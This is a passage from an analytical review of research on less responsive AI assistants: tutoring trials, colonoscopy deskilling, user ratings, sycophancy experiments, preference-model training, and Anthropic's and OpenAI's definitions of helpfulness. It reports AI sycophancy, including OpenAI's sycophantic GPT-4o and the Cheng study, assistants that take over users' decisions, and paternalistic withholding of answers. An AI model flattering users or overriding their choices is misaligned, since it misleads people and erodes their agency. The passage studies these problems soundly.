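In a much longer trial, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy learning site, over two school years in 18 middle schools in one district. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, but students have to start the conversation. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual sessions, which in most schools included other practice software without an AI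 tutor.

The programme raised maths scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. But it changed the practice software as well as adding a tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found hourly gains of 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain.

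Students also used the tutor too little for it to be a likely cause. In the second year, 96% of the 563 students with detailed records messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the typical student contacted it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages contained little mathematical thinking:

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
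|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's own question | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task message | 9.3% |

The short answers are ambiguous. A tutor that asks "What is 6 × 8?" invites a one-word reply, and a student who types 48 might have thought hard or guessed.

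In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default, but this did not detectably change how often students used it. NUMI started a walkthrough after a mistake, and students with the tutor and the mastery rule averaged 2.3 walkthroughs in a single class. Making an assistant easy to find was not enough, so it may have to step in at the right moment. LA School Report describes similarly low use of a different AI tutoring programme. Students used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

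Software can also get students to do more work by changing the order of their problems. AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* describes a study in which a system adapted that order to each student. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam taken without AI. They also spent longer on the work, made more attempts and had better exchanges with the chatbot, and these differences accounted for almost all of the gain.

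### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added study or learning modes to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2025. In these modes, the chatbot asks questions, gives hints and checks understanding instead of giving a finished answer. A student who asks for help with a quadratic equation might first have to say which method they would try.

These modes resemble the tutor in the Turkish trial, except that users normally choose them and can switch back to ordinary answers. Many may never choose them. Liu and colleagues' AI would also give hints, but most people used it mainly to get answers. According to FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

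The Khanmigo trial is only a rough guide to how people use study modes. Its participants were struggling middle-school students in compulsory sessions, and an adult who turns on a study mode to learn statistics may be much keener to answer its questions. That keenness could also explain any better results among people who used the mode, as with Liu and colleagues' hint-seekers. A fair test would randomly assign some people to the study mode and others to the ordinary chatbot, record how often each group left its assigned mode, and test everyone without AI.

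### Drafting an essay before using AI

Teachers can require a first attempt without changing the chatbot at all. Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2027), in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, report on three years of a first-year computing course at the University of Auckland, in which students wrote two short essays on ethical questions such as AI in hiring. In 2024 and 2025, students could use AI as they liked if they disclosed it. In 2026, they had to follow a set procedure:

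1. Write a complete draft alone, covering at least two groups affected by the issue and one counterargument.
2. Ask an AI tool to refine the draft without rewriting it. Students could skip this step.
3. Accept suggestions that made the essay clearer and reject any that changed its argument.
4. Submit the draft and final essay with a short reflection on how they differed, and disclose any use of AI.

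The share of students who used AI rose from about two-thirds to 93%, but how they used it changed. Among those who used AI, the share using it to brainstorm the first essay fell from 47% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, while the share using it for grammar and style rose from 61% to 91%. More than 80% said they had rejected or modified some of its suggestions, most often to protect their own ideas. One student wrote, "My opinion is much better than AI's." Markers saw signs of critical engagement with AI in 81% of the first essays and 77% of the second.

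These figures do not show how much the procedure increased critical engagement, because markers had not recorded such engagement in earlier years. Students also had a reason to describe themselves as critical users, since the reflection was worth a quarter of the marks.

Using AI did not detectably improve scores. On the second essay in 2026, students who used it averaged 14.8 out of 16 and those who did not averaged 14.5. Scores this high left little room for improvement, and most of the marks were for reasoning, evidence and reflection, whereas students mainly used AI to polish their language. All students, including those who did not use AI, had to write a draft first, so this comparison does not show whether drafting first led to better essays. Comparing years does not show this either, because the essay topics and marking scheme changed in 2026. A randomised comparison would be needed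 to find out.

### Doctors who returned to working without AI

The main evidence on lost skill among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. After its introduction, the software was active only on some days.

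Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the software may have become less motivated and less focused without it.

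But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of the diagnostic examinations in the study. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

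The examinations done with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before they had the software, even though this kind of AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in earlier randomised trials. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

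The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. It found no lasting decline in how often the doctors detected a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
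|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had more practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss.

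Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors work without AI all the time. If so, the risk would be greatest in hospitals where doctors keep switching between working with and without AI, or when software they normally rely on breaks down.

Both studies concern a possible drawback of constant help. Neither tested less responsive help, because the software marked suspected growths as soon as it detected them. Budzyń and colleagues propose research on cognitive forcing as a way to protect doctors' skills. For example, the software could wait until the doctor had inspected a section of bowel and then mark anything they had missed. The doctor might have to go back over the same section, which would lengthen the procedure, and a growth that the software had detected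 the first time might be out of view the second.

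## How users rate assistants that make them work

A doctor may well dislike software that makes them inspect the same section of bowel twice, even if the extra work preserves their skill. Several research teams scored people's work and also asked them to rate the assistant, and the people who did better often gave lower ratings. Developers use ratings like these to train AI models, so it matters what the ratings measure.

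### Better results and lower ratings

The four experiments in this table compared a more demanding or challenging assistant with an easier one, or with none. Numerical ratings are out of five.

| Study and design | Change in performance | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: forcing steps before or around AI advice | Found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong (27%, compared with 8%), with no significant change overall | Software seemed more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64). Trust (3.72, compared with 3.91) and wish to use it often (3.62, compared with 3.78) not significantly lower |
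| Chiang and colleagues: interactive devil's advocate against the AI model | Accuracy up by 0.135 standard deviations | Lowest rating of own performance in any condition (4.11). Teammates' information seemed less useful (3.82, compared with 4.41) |
| Kewenig and colleagues: planning panels before a draft | First brief better by 0.29 standard deviations | AI 0.34 points less helpful, and sense of control 0.25 points lower |
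| *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*: politically slanted assistant | Evaluated information better and with less bias | Less trust than in a neutral assistant |

Buçinca and colleagues report in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, however, only the ratings of complexity differed significantly between the forcing designs and ordinary AI advice. People preferred either kind of help to none. They rated their wish to use the software without AI at only 3.13, and found the task much harder that way.

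The stronger evidence of a conflict comes from differences between individuals. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse. This does not prove that a design has to lose people's trust to help them, because people who trust an adviser are more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who trusted the AI more did tend to follow more of its wrong suggestions. But people who were keener to use the software also found the right ingredient less often when the AI was correct, which too much trust cannot explain. Perhaps less careful participants gave higher ratings.

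In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, significantly below the average of 4.42 out of five among groups whose advocate made only opening criticisms of the model. The lower rating may have been more realistic, since every condition averaged above four on a task that even the AI model often got wrong.

These groups did not seem to blame the advocate. People thought interactive advocates were better than advocates that stopped after their opening criticisms, and felt they collaborated with them more. They gave the low ratings to their group's own performance and their teammates' information. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument caused discomfort or discord. The advocate may also have made people notice that some of their teammates' reasons were weak.

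Challenging users does not always lower their ratings of an assistant. In the South Korean experiment with juniors and seniors, people were more satisfied with the discussion when the AI objected. In the trials of slanted assistants, people overrated neutral assistants and underrated slanted ones, but a pair with opposing slants closed the gap between perceived and actual performance. Designers may therefore be able to keep the benefits of challenging users without losing their trust.

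### What people can and cannot report

People can say whether they felt rushed or annoyed and whether they want to use an assistant again, but they have much more trouble judging how well they would have done with a different one. Kewenig and colleagues' participants used only one version of the software for their first brief, so they had nothing to compare it with. They also rated its helpfulness before they wrote the second brief and before the recall test three days later, so the ratings could not reflect how they did on either.

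People can also misjudge their work with AI after the fact. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and research on chat records in which people overestimated how much they had shaped the goals of the work. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, students who got complete answers rated their understanding highly despite poor grades.

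These problems affect how to read the best-known survey on the subject. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used AI at least weekly when they thought critically while using it and how much effort it took. The workers gave 936 examples from their jobs. According to a summary in Campus Technology (2025), those with more confidence in AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills applied more.

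Shaw and Nave's results suggest that confidence in AI may reduce scrutiny. But people may also feel confident about AI on routine tasks that need little scrutiny, such as shortening an email. Microsoft Research, which ran the survey with Carnegie Mellon University, has since suggested that people may check output more carefully when they think more is at stake. If they judge the stakes correctly, some of the checking they skipped was unnecessary.

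The survey also measured how much effort people noticed making, which can differ from how well they reasoned. The essay writers in Zhi and colleagues' study seemed not to notice how the chatbot affected their work. A worker might report thinking hard about an AI-written report and still miss its main error.

### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people rated everyday conversations with Claude. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that the AI would distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. For example, a user might ask whether a relative is toxic and get a firm verdict, or have the AI write every message to a romantic partner and send each one unchanged.

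Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations that the researchers analysed with AI classifiers. The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk.

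Ratings were more mixed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that conflicted with their values, or had let it distort their value judgments. Some had sent messages the AI wrote and then returned to say "it wasn't me". Low approval in these cases is unsurprising, because regret was often one of the signs researchers used to identify them. Still, the contrast suggests that ratings can reflect harm only if users have already noticed it.

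The high approval does not prove that people prefer an assistant that takes over. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so users may have liked the tone or the factual advice, and nobody rated an alternative in which Claude handed the decision back. The people who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues accept that the pattern could reflect a lasting wish to defer, which a user might still endorse a year later.

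### Preferring agreement

Researchers studying sycophancy can randomly assign whether an AI agrees with someone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this third experiment on willingness to make amends.

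Across the three experiments, people who got support rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than those who got criticism, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also preferred the assistant that supported them. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), with the same title, covers two of the experiments. In both, support raised ratings of the answer's quality by 9%, trust by 6% to 9%, and willingness to use the AI again by 13%.

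Both kinds of chatbot required about the same effort, so effort is unlikely to explain the difference. People described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests they did not recognise the flattery and discount it.

Even so, people tolerated criticism quite well. In the live conversations, they rated the supportive chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical one's on a seven-point scale. That was a 9% increase, so the critical chatbot must have averaged about five out of seven, even though the researchers had told it to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A chatbot that set out both sides might have lost even less approval, but the experiment did not include one.

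The live conversations also had no independent judgment of who was at fault. Some people may have had nothing to apologise for, so being less willing to apologise did not necessarily mean they had judged the situation worse. The imagined disputes are better evidence of error, although the standard for fault in those was the opinion of online readers.

### How ratings train a model

To make an assistant, developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust how it responds. People's judgments of which response is better, known as preference data, have long been a main source for this second stage. A common method has four steps:

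1. A model writes two responses to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict such choices by giving each response a score.
3. The assistant writes new responses, and the preference model scores them.
4. Training makes the kinds of response that score highly more common.

In a standard version, the scores predict people's choices through this formula:

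*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Here *s*A and *s*B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of about 0.85 gives the higher-scoring one a 70% chance.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people often give feedback on a response before they have acted on it, checked its claims or experienced the consequences. Someone who compares answers to another person's question may never experience those consequences. When a hint makes the next problem easier, that benefit can affect the hint's score only if the rater foresees it.

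In an example with invented numbers, a maths assistant gives complete solutions to half of its students and hints to the other half. When people compare the two kinds of help immediately, 70% prefer the complete solution. A week later, students who got hints solve 80% of similar problems alone, compared with 65% for students who got solutions. The preference data don't include these test results, so a preference model trained on them scores complete solutions about 0.85 higher than hints.

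How much this changes the assistant depends on how strongly developers train it towards the scores. In a common formula, training multiplies the odds of a complete solution by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in scores and a smaller *β* lets the assistant move further from its original behaviour. With *β* at 0.2, the odds rise from even to about 69 to 1, so the assistant gives a complete solution 98.6% of the time, even though 30% of people preferred hints.

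Now suppose people make the comparison after the test instead, and 60% prefer the hint. With the same *β*, the assistant would end up giving hints about 88% of the time, even though only the timing of the question has changed.

Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often supplement human feedback, which remains central, with training data generated from written principles. They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over from the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 responses to each. When a user asked for a value judgment, giving a direct verdict counted as disempowering, while referring the user back to their own values did not.

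The researchers then had the preference model choose the response it rated highest from larger and larger sets of these responses. The share of disempowering responses among its choices changed little as the sets grew, but it should have risen if the model favoured direct verdicts. The model therefore had not simply reproduced the pattern in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it did not reliably favour the more restrained responses either. The AI that classified the responses was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a weak preference.

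An assistant trained only on immediate ratings would tend to drop steps that people dislike at first but value later. Sharma and colleagues' test does not show that Anthropic's training has this effect. The test also covered personal and moral choices, so a preference model might score hints on a maths problem differently.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied whether people change their ratings after using an answer. Eight participants used a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, then prompted them again when it detected a related event. For example, someone who had asked for travel advice might get the second prompt after receiving a booking confirmation. The extension captured 182 conversations and collected follow-up ratings for 71 of them.

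Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and trust fell more often than it rose. Participants said they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. The change in trust was only just significant (*p* = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities people rated, so chance could easily explain it. The study is some evidence that immediate ratings can be too high. It did not test less responsive assistants, so it is not evidence that ratings of hints or objections rise later.

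### When a low rating is justified

A better result isn't always worth the extra time. Participants using Kewenig and colleagues' planning panels took about 11.5 minutes longer on the first brief, which costs about £3.80 at the £20 an hour they earned. A company choosing a policy for thousands of employees might gladly pay that for a slightly better brief, but someone writing a routine note might not.

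People also reported a higher workload with the panels, 4.71 out of 10 compared with 3.96. Their average rating of how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt rose from 2.59 to 3.59. The difference in workload mostly disappeared on the second brief, when nobody had the panels, so the complaints about effort seem to reflect real extra work from using the panels.

Much of that extra effort may have come from using the interface rather than from thinking about the topic. Writing prompts, managing the AI and keeping track of ideas all became significantly more demanding. The increases for understanding the topic and developing arguments were smaller and not statistically significant. In comments, some people asked for easier ways to correct the whole document or to lock sentences they wanted to keep. Better software might reduce this burden while keeping the planning.

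Buçinca and colleagues' results also fit the idea that ratings partly reflect the burden on users. People found the task no harder with forcing than with ordinary advice (2.84 compared with 2.86 out of five), and their trust and wish to use the software did not fall significantly. But they found the software more complex, which could matter more to someone who had to use it every day.

Extra effort does not explain every low rating. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, most measures of workload did not differ significantly between conditions, yet the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. In the trials of slanted assistants, people's trust matched the help they got more closely with a pair of opposing assistants than with one, although using two probably took at least as much effort. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred support to criticism, though neither required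 more work than the other.

The weight a rating deserves therefore depends on the question. When people say a step was frustrating, that is good evidence of a drawback, but they can be wrong about how well they did, which researchers can check. Answers to "How helpful was the AI?" are harder to interpret because they combine the drawbacks with a guess about the benefit. A writer who gives the planning panels a low score may not have known that the brief was better, or may have noticed and decided that the improvement was not worth the extra minutes.

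Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing people how their work compared with the work of ordinary chatbot users, then asking them to rate the assistant again. If ratings rose, people had probably underestimated the benefit. If ratings stayed low, people may have thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. That could be reasonable for someone who rarely writes briefs, but a poor judgment for someone who writes them every week and has many chances to use what they learned from the panels.

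## What the evidence means for defining and training helpfulness

When users give planning panels a low score, a developer has to decide whether the panels failed or whether the quality of the work should count too. The answer depends on what the developer means by helpfulness. Helpfulness is one of the main *alignment targets* for assistants (the behaviour or values that developers try to train them to have), but the word has at least four meanings. The best reply is usually the same under all of them, but it differs when someone asks for work that they might be better off doing themselves.

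### Four definitions and one proof

A first-year student asks an assistant to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. The usual short proof starts by supposing that √2 = *a*/*b*, with the fraction in its lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a* must be even, and we can write it as 2*c*. That gives *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even too. But *a* and *b* can't both be even if the fraction is in its lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

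The assistant could write all of this out at once. It could also give the first line and ask what *a*² = 2*b*² reveals about *a*. Which reply is more helpful depends on the definition:

- Doing what is asked. The assistant writes out the proof. This is the easiest definition to check, because anyone who knows some mathematics can see whether the proof is there and correct.
- Serving the goal behind the request. The student may be preparing for an exam on proofs, or may just need the result for a physics report. The assistant has to infer the goal or ask about it.
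- Giving help the person would endorse on reflection. What counts is the choice the student would make with time to think and the relevant facts, such as what the exam will cover.
- Improving long-term outcomes. The assistant gives whatever leads to the best results later, such as exam marks, whether or not the student agrees.

| Definition | Needs it for a physics report | Preparing for an exam | Has thought about the exam and still wants the proof |
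|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what is asked | Proof | Proof | Proof |
| Serving the goal | Proof | Hint | Hint, if passing is still the goal |
| Endorsed on reflection | Proof | Probably a hint | Proof |
| Long-term outcomes | Hint, if proofs will matter later | Hint | Hint |

The definitions differ most for a student who has thought about the exam and still wants the proof, perhaps because another assignment is due in the morning. An assistant that aims only to improve exam marks would keep withholding the proof.

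The table also includes hints on the assumption that they work, but in the Turkish trial, students with the hint-giving tutor did no better on the test than students without AI. A student who reflected on that evidence might decide to work without AI. Complete answers can still produce the best total results for someone who will rarely work alone, so an assistant that aims at long-term outcomes should often write the proof.

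Endorsement on reflection is hard to observe. The student may be glad to have the proof that night, regret it in the exam and stop caring after passing. Exam results also depend on luck, so later regret doesn't show that the help was wrong. A fairer test is what the student would have chosen with the information available at the time. The assistant can try to predict that choice, or it can give the student the information and ask.

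### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic draws on all four definitions in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic says Claude should weigh what the user wants from this reply, the goal behind the request, unstated standards (such as keeping to the same programming language), the user's right to make their own decisions, and the user's wellbeing, including in the long term. It distinguishes this kind of helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and from pleasing the user.

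Anthropic considers relying on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, might not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. If the student had mentioned wanting to get better at proofs, that would favour giving a hint. Without any such sign, the comparison with code favours giving the whole proof.

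Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that being too unhelpful is as real a risk as being too harmful. It says Claude should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and should ask when a request is ambiguous.

Companies that build products on Claude can restrict its default behavior. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should follow the instruction, because the airline may well have a legitimate reason, and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. A tutoring company could presumably have Claude withhold finished proofs in the same way, and students would know it was withholding them.

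OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false premises. A larger rewrite followed on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

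The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added default behaviour to support human agency.

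Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage relevant to the student's request, in which OpenAI warns against two errors. One is following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, which fails people in cases they didn't anticipate. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgment with the model's. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, the model can mention that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide "as a decision the user has already made".

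This rule is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's wording seems to let Claude give a hint straight away if it has good grounds to predict that the student would endorse one. Under OpenAI's wording, the model can explain why a hint might be better, but the student has to choose. In practice the difference may be small, since Anthropic also warns against paternalism. Both documents support giving the proof to a student who has thought about the exam and still wants it.

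Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that are obvious on several grounds, so they teach little about hard cases. The angry email example may have this weakness, because most people can easily imagine regretting sending one, but it is much less clear whether a tired student will regret being given a finished proof.

Writing down a target doesn't ensure that a model meets it. In an earlier Model Spec, OpenAI instructed models not to be sycophantic and to push back politely in some situations, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The company still released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

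OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds that current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of the Model Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them.

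### Proposals to aim at later benefit

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) want developers to change what they train for. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they argue that current methods rely too heavily on what users prefer in the moment, a problem they call *alignment myopia*. Their review covers possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. It includes a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Denton and colleagues point out that people need this expertise to supervise AI well, so losing it could matter even if the AI is always available.

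They don't think a longer time horizon is enough. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, first aimed for clicks and views. Many later switched to longer-term measures, but these often tracked whether people kept coming back, which people also do when they're hooked. An AI tutor could have the same problem, because a student who returns every night since they still can't write a proof would look like a success.

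Denton and colleagues also argue that training on written principles doesn't solve the problem by itself, because developers still mostly judge isolated responses. One finished proof may do no harm, but thirty in a row could leave a student unable to start a proof, and that harm wouldn't be visible in any single reply.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower proposal that each provider offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. It would be for emotional support and guidance on everyday life, such as relationships, hard decisions and self-improvement. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summarising and finding information.

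Users of this mode would pick one of three roles. A *concierge* does the task, a *collaborator* thinks it through with the user, and a *coach* challenges the user. If a student asked for the proof, a concierge would write it, a collaborator might work through each line with the student, and a coach might ask for an attempt first.

The experiments on learning suggest that immediate preference can be a poor target even for coding, depending on what the user is trying to do. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. That is a loss for someone who wants to learn the library, but it may not matter to someone who needs a script once. The type of task is therefore not enough to decide when to train for immediate preference.

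Neither paper tests an assistant trained the way it recommends. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve. This is evidence of a problem with current assistants, but it doesn't show that a coach would do better.

### Paternalism

The usual objection to such proposals is that an AI company should not decide what is good for its users. OpenAI defends its approach partly on these grounds. It says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Similarly, a company that trained its assistant to withhold proofs from everyone would be deciding that understanding mathematics matters more than finishing sooner. Denton and colleagues raise the same problem with their own proposal, because ideas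 of wellbeing differ between people and cultures.

Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode, get a brief reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and be able to overrule it. The reason should refer to the user's stated goals or to evidence. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels also steer people.

A default can affect what people do while leaving them free to choose. Maier and colleagues' assistant gave guidance by default, and when that was the only intervention, most people never asked it for a complete answer.

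Choosing a mode in advance creates another difficulty, because the student might turn on hints in September and then demand a finished proof in November. The earlier choice may reflect their considered view, or they may have learned something since. Refusing would hold the student to a choice they may have good reason to change, but giving in at once would make the mode fail when they most need it. One compromise is to remind the student of the earlier choice and give the proof if they ask again. Maier and colleagues' short messages were a similar nudge, and people who got them asked for fewer complete answers.

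### Feigned disagreement and hidden delays

Some less responsive designs mislead people. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, people in the waiting condition saw a message saying the AI was processing the image, but the AI was simulated. A devil's advocate can also mislead people if it presents an assigned objection as its own view.

Feigned disagreement can also make people less accurate. Someone who mistakes an assigned objection for an independent second opinion will give it too much weight, and so may reject good advice.

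The obvious reply to this objection is that the assistant can tell people what it is doing. It can offer the best case against a plan without pretending to believe it, or explain that it is pausing so that the user can make their own estimate. The objection applies mainly to delays and arguments, because hints, questions and planning panels need no pretence.

However, disclosure could change the effects. Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. Labeling an objection as assigned would weaken it if people respond because they think someone believes it, but should matter less if the reasons themselves help. Honestly explaining a pause might make it more useful, since few people in Tan and colleagues' experiment described using the time.

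To test whether pauses and objections still help when people understand them, researchers could randomly give people no pause, an unexplained pause, or the same pause with an explanation of its purpose. They could also randomize whether objections carry a label saying that the assistant would have argued against either side. An honest assistant can't use a design that works only while people misunderstand it.

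### Unequal benefit

Less help may also benefit some people more than others. Forcing people to think first may help those with a high need for cognition more, although the evidence is weak. Novices may know too little to act on a hint, and experts may have already thought of it. But in Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, the more informative AI seemed to hurt only the weaker participants' later performance. If that result holds up, the people who struggle most may gain the most from less help.

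Letting people choose a mode could make the inequality worse, because the students who turn on a hint mode may be the ones who need it least. Denton and colleagues note that learners who manage their own study well may be better able to avoid the harms of AI, but many students are still learning to judge when to rely on it.

In a hypothetical class of 100, complete solutions lower the exam scores of 30 keen students by three marks each and those of the other 70 by ten marks each. Giving hints instead would prevent all of these losses.

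| Setting | Average loss, keen students | Average loss, other students | Average loss, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions for everyone | 3 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Hints only for those who choose them (the 30 keen students) | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Hints by default (20 of the others switch them off) | 0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Here, an optional mode helps a little on average but widens the gap between the two groups from seven marks to ten. Making hints the default helps much more and narrows the gap, but it also steers users more. A developer can't fully address worries about both paternalism and inequality with the same setting.

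Another reply is to fit the help to each person, as a good tutor does, but the assistant then has to judge what each person can do. Anderson and colleagues recommend comparing which groups get agreement, disagreement or refusal. Developers would also need to compare how each group does later, because the same treatment can affect groups differently.

### Users who leave

A company that trains its assistant to be a better tutor might lose users to a rival that just answers. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that seems intrusive or moralising could put people off, and that companies have commercial reasons to reward quick, pleasant conversations. They also note that users complained when an assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold.

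Companies keep the ordinary mode as the default so that users don't have to go elsewhere for a quick reply. This protects the company, but it also limits the benefit to people who choose the other mode. Schools and hospitals have more room to act, because they choose software for the people who use it and can look at exam results or missed diagnoses as well as satisfaction. However, pupils can still use another chatbot at home.

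It is unclear how many people would leave a demanding assistant. The ratings in the experiments suggest the loss would be modest, since people rated the quality of even Cheng and colleagues' harshly critical chatbot as fairly good. But no participant had to decide whether to keep paying for a demanding assistant when they could easily switch to an easier one.

### Changing the interface or the model

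Developers may not need to retrain their models. Nearly all the less responsive assistants in the experiments were ordinary models with special instructions or a different interface, so the evidence in their favour supports changing the product's design, which is also quicker than retraining.

Anderson and colleagues reply that an interface isn't enough if the model behind it still aims for immediate approval, because the two will keep working against each other. Some earlier results support this. Teo and colleagues' AI teachers changed little when instructed to hold back, and Everett and colleagues' AI did not seem to analyse cases independently when told to. But Eleftheriou and colleagues' hint-giving chatbot ignored requests for the final answer even though it had no special training.

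Instructions may be enough to get an assistant to follow a clear rule such as "don't give the final answer". Training can help most with the harder task of deciding when a particular student needs help.

### Learning when to give which kind of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues ran the best test so far, in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024). They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward over time, and trained their software on records of earlier decisions that people had made with AI. The software then chose what kind of support to give for each new decision, including none.

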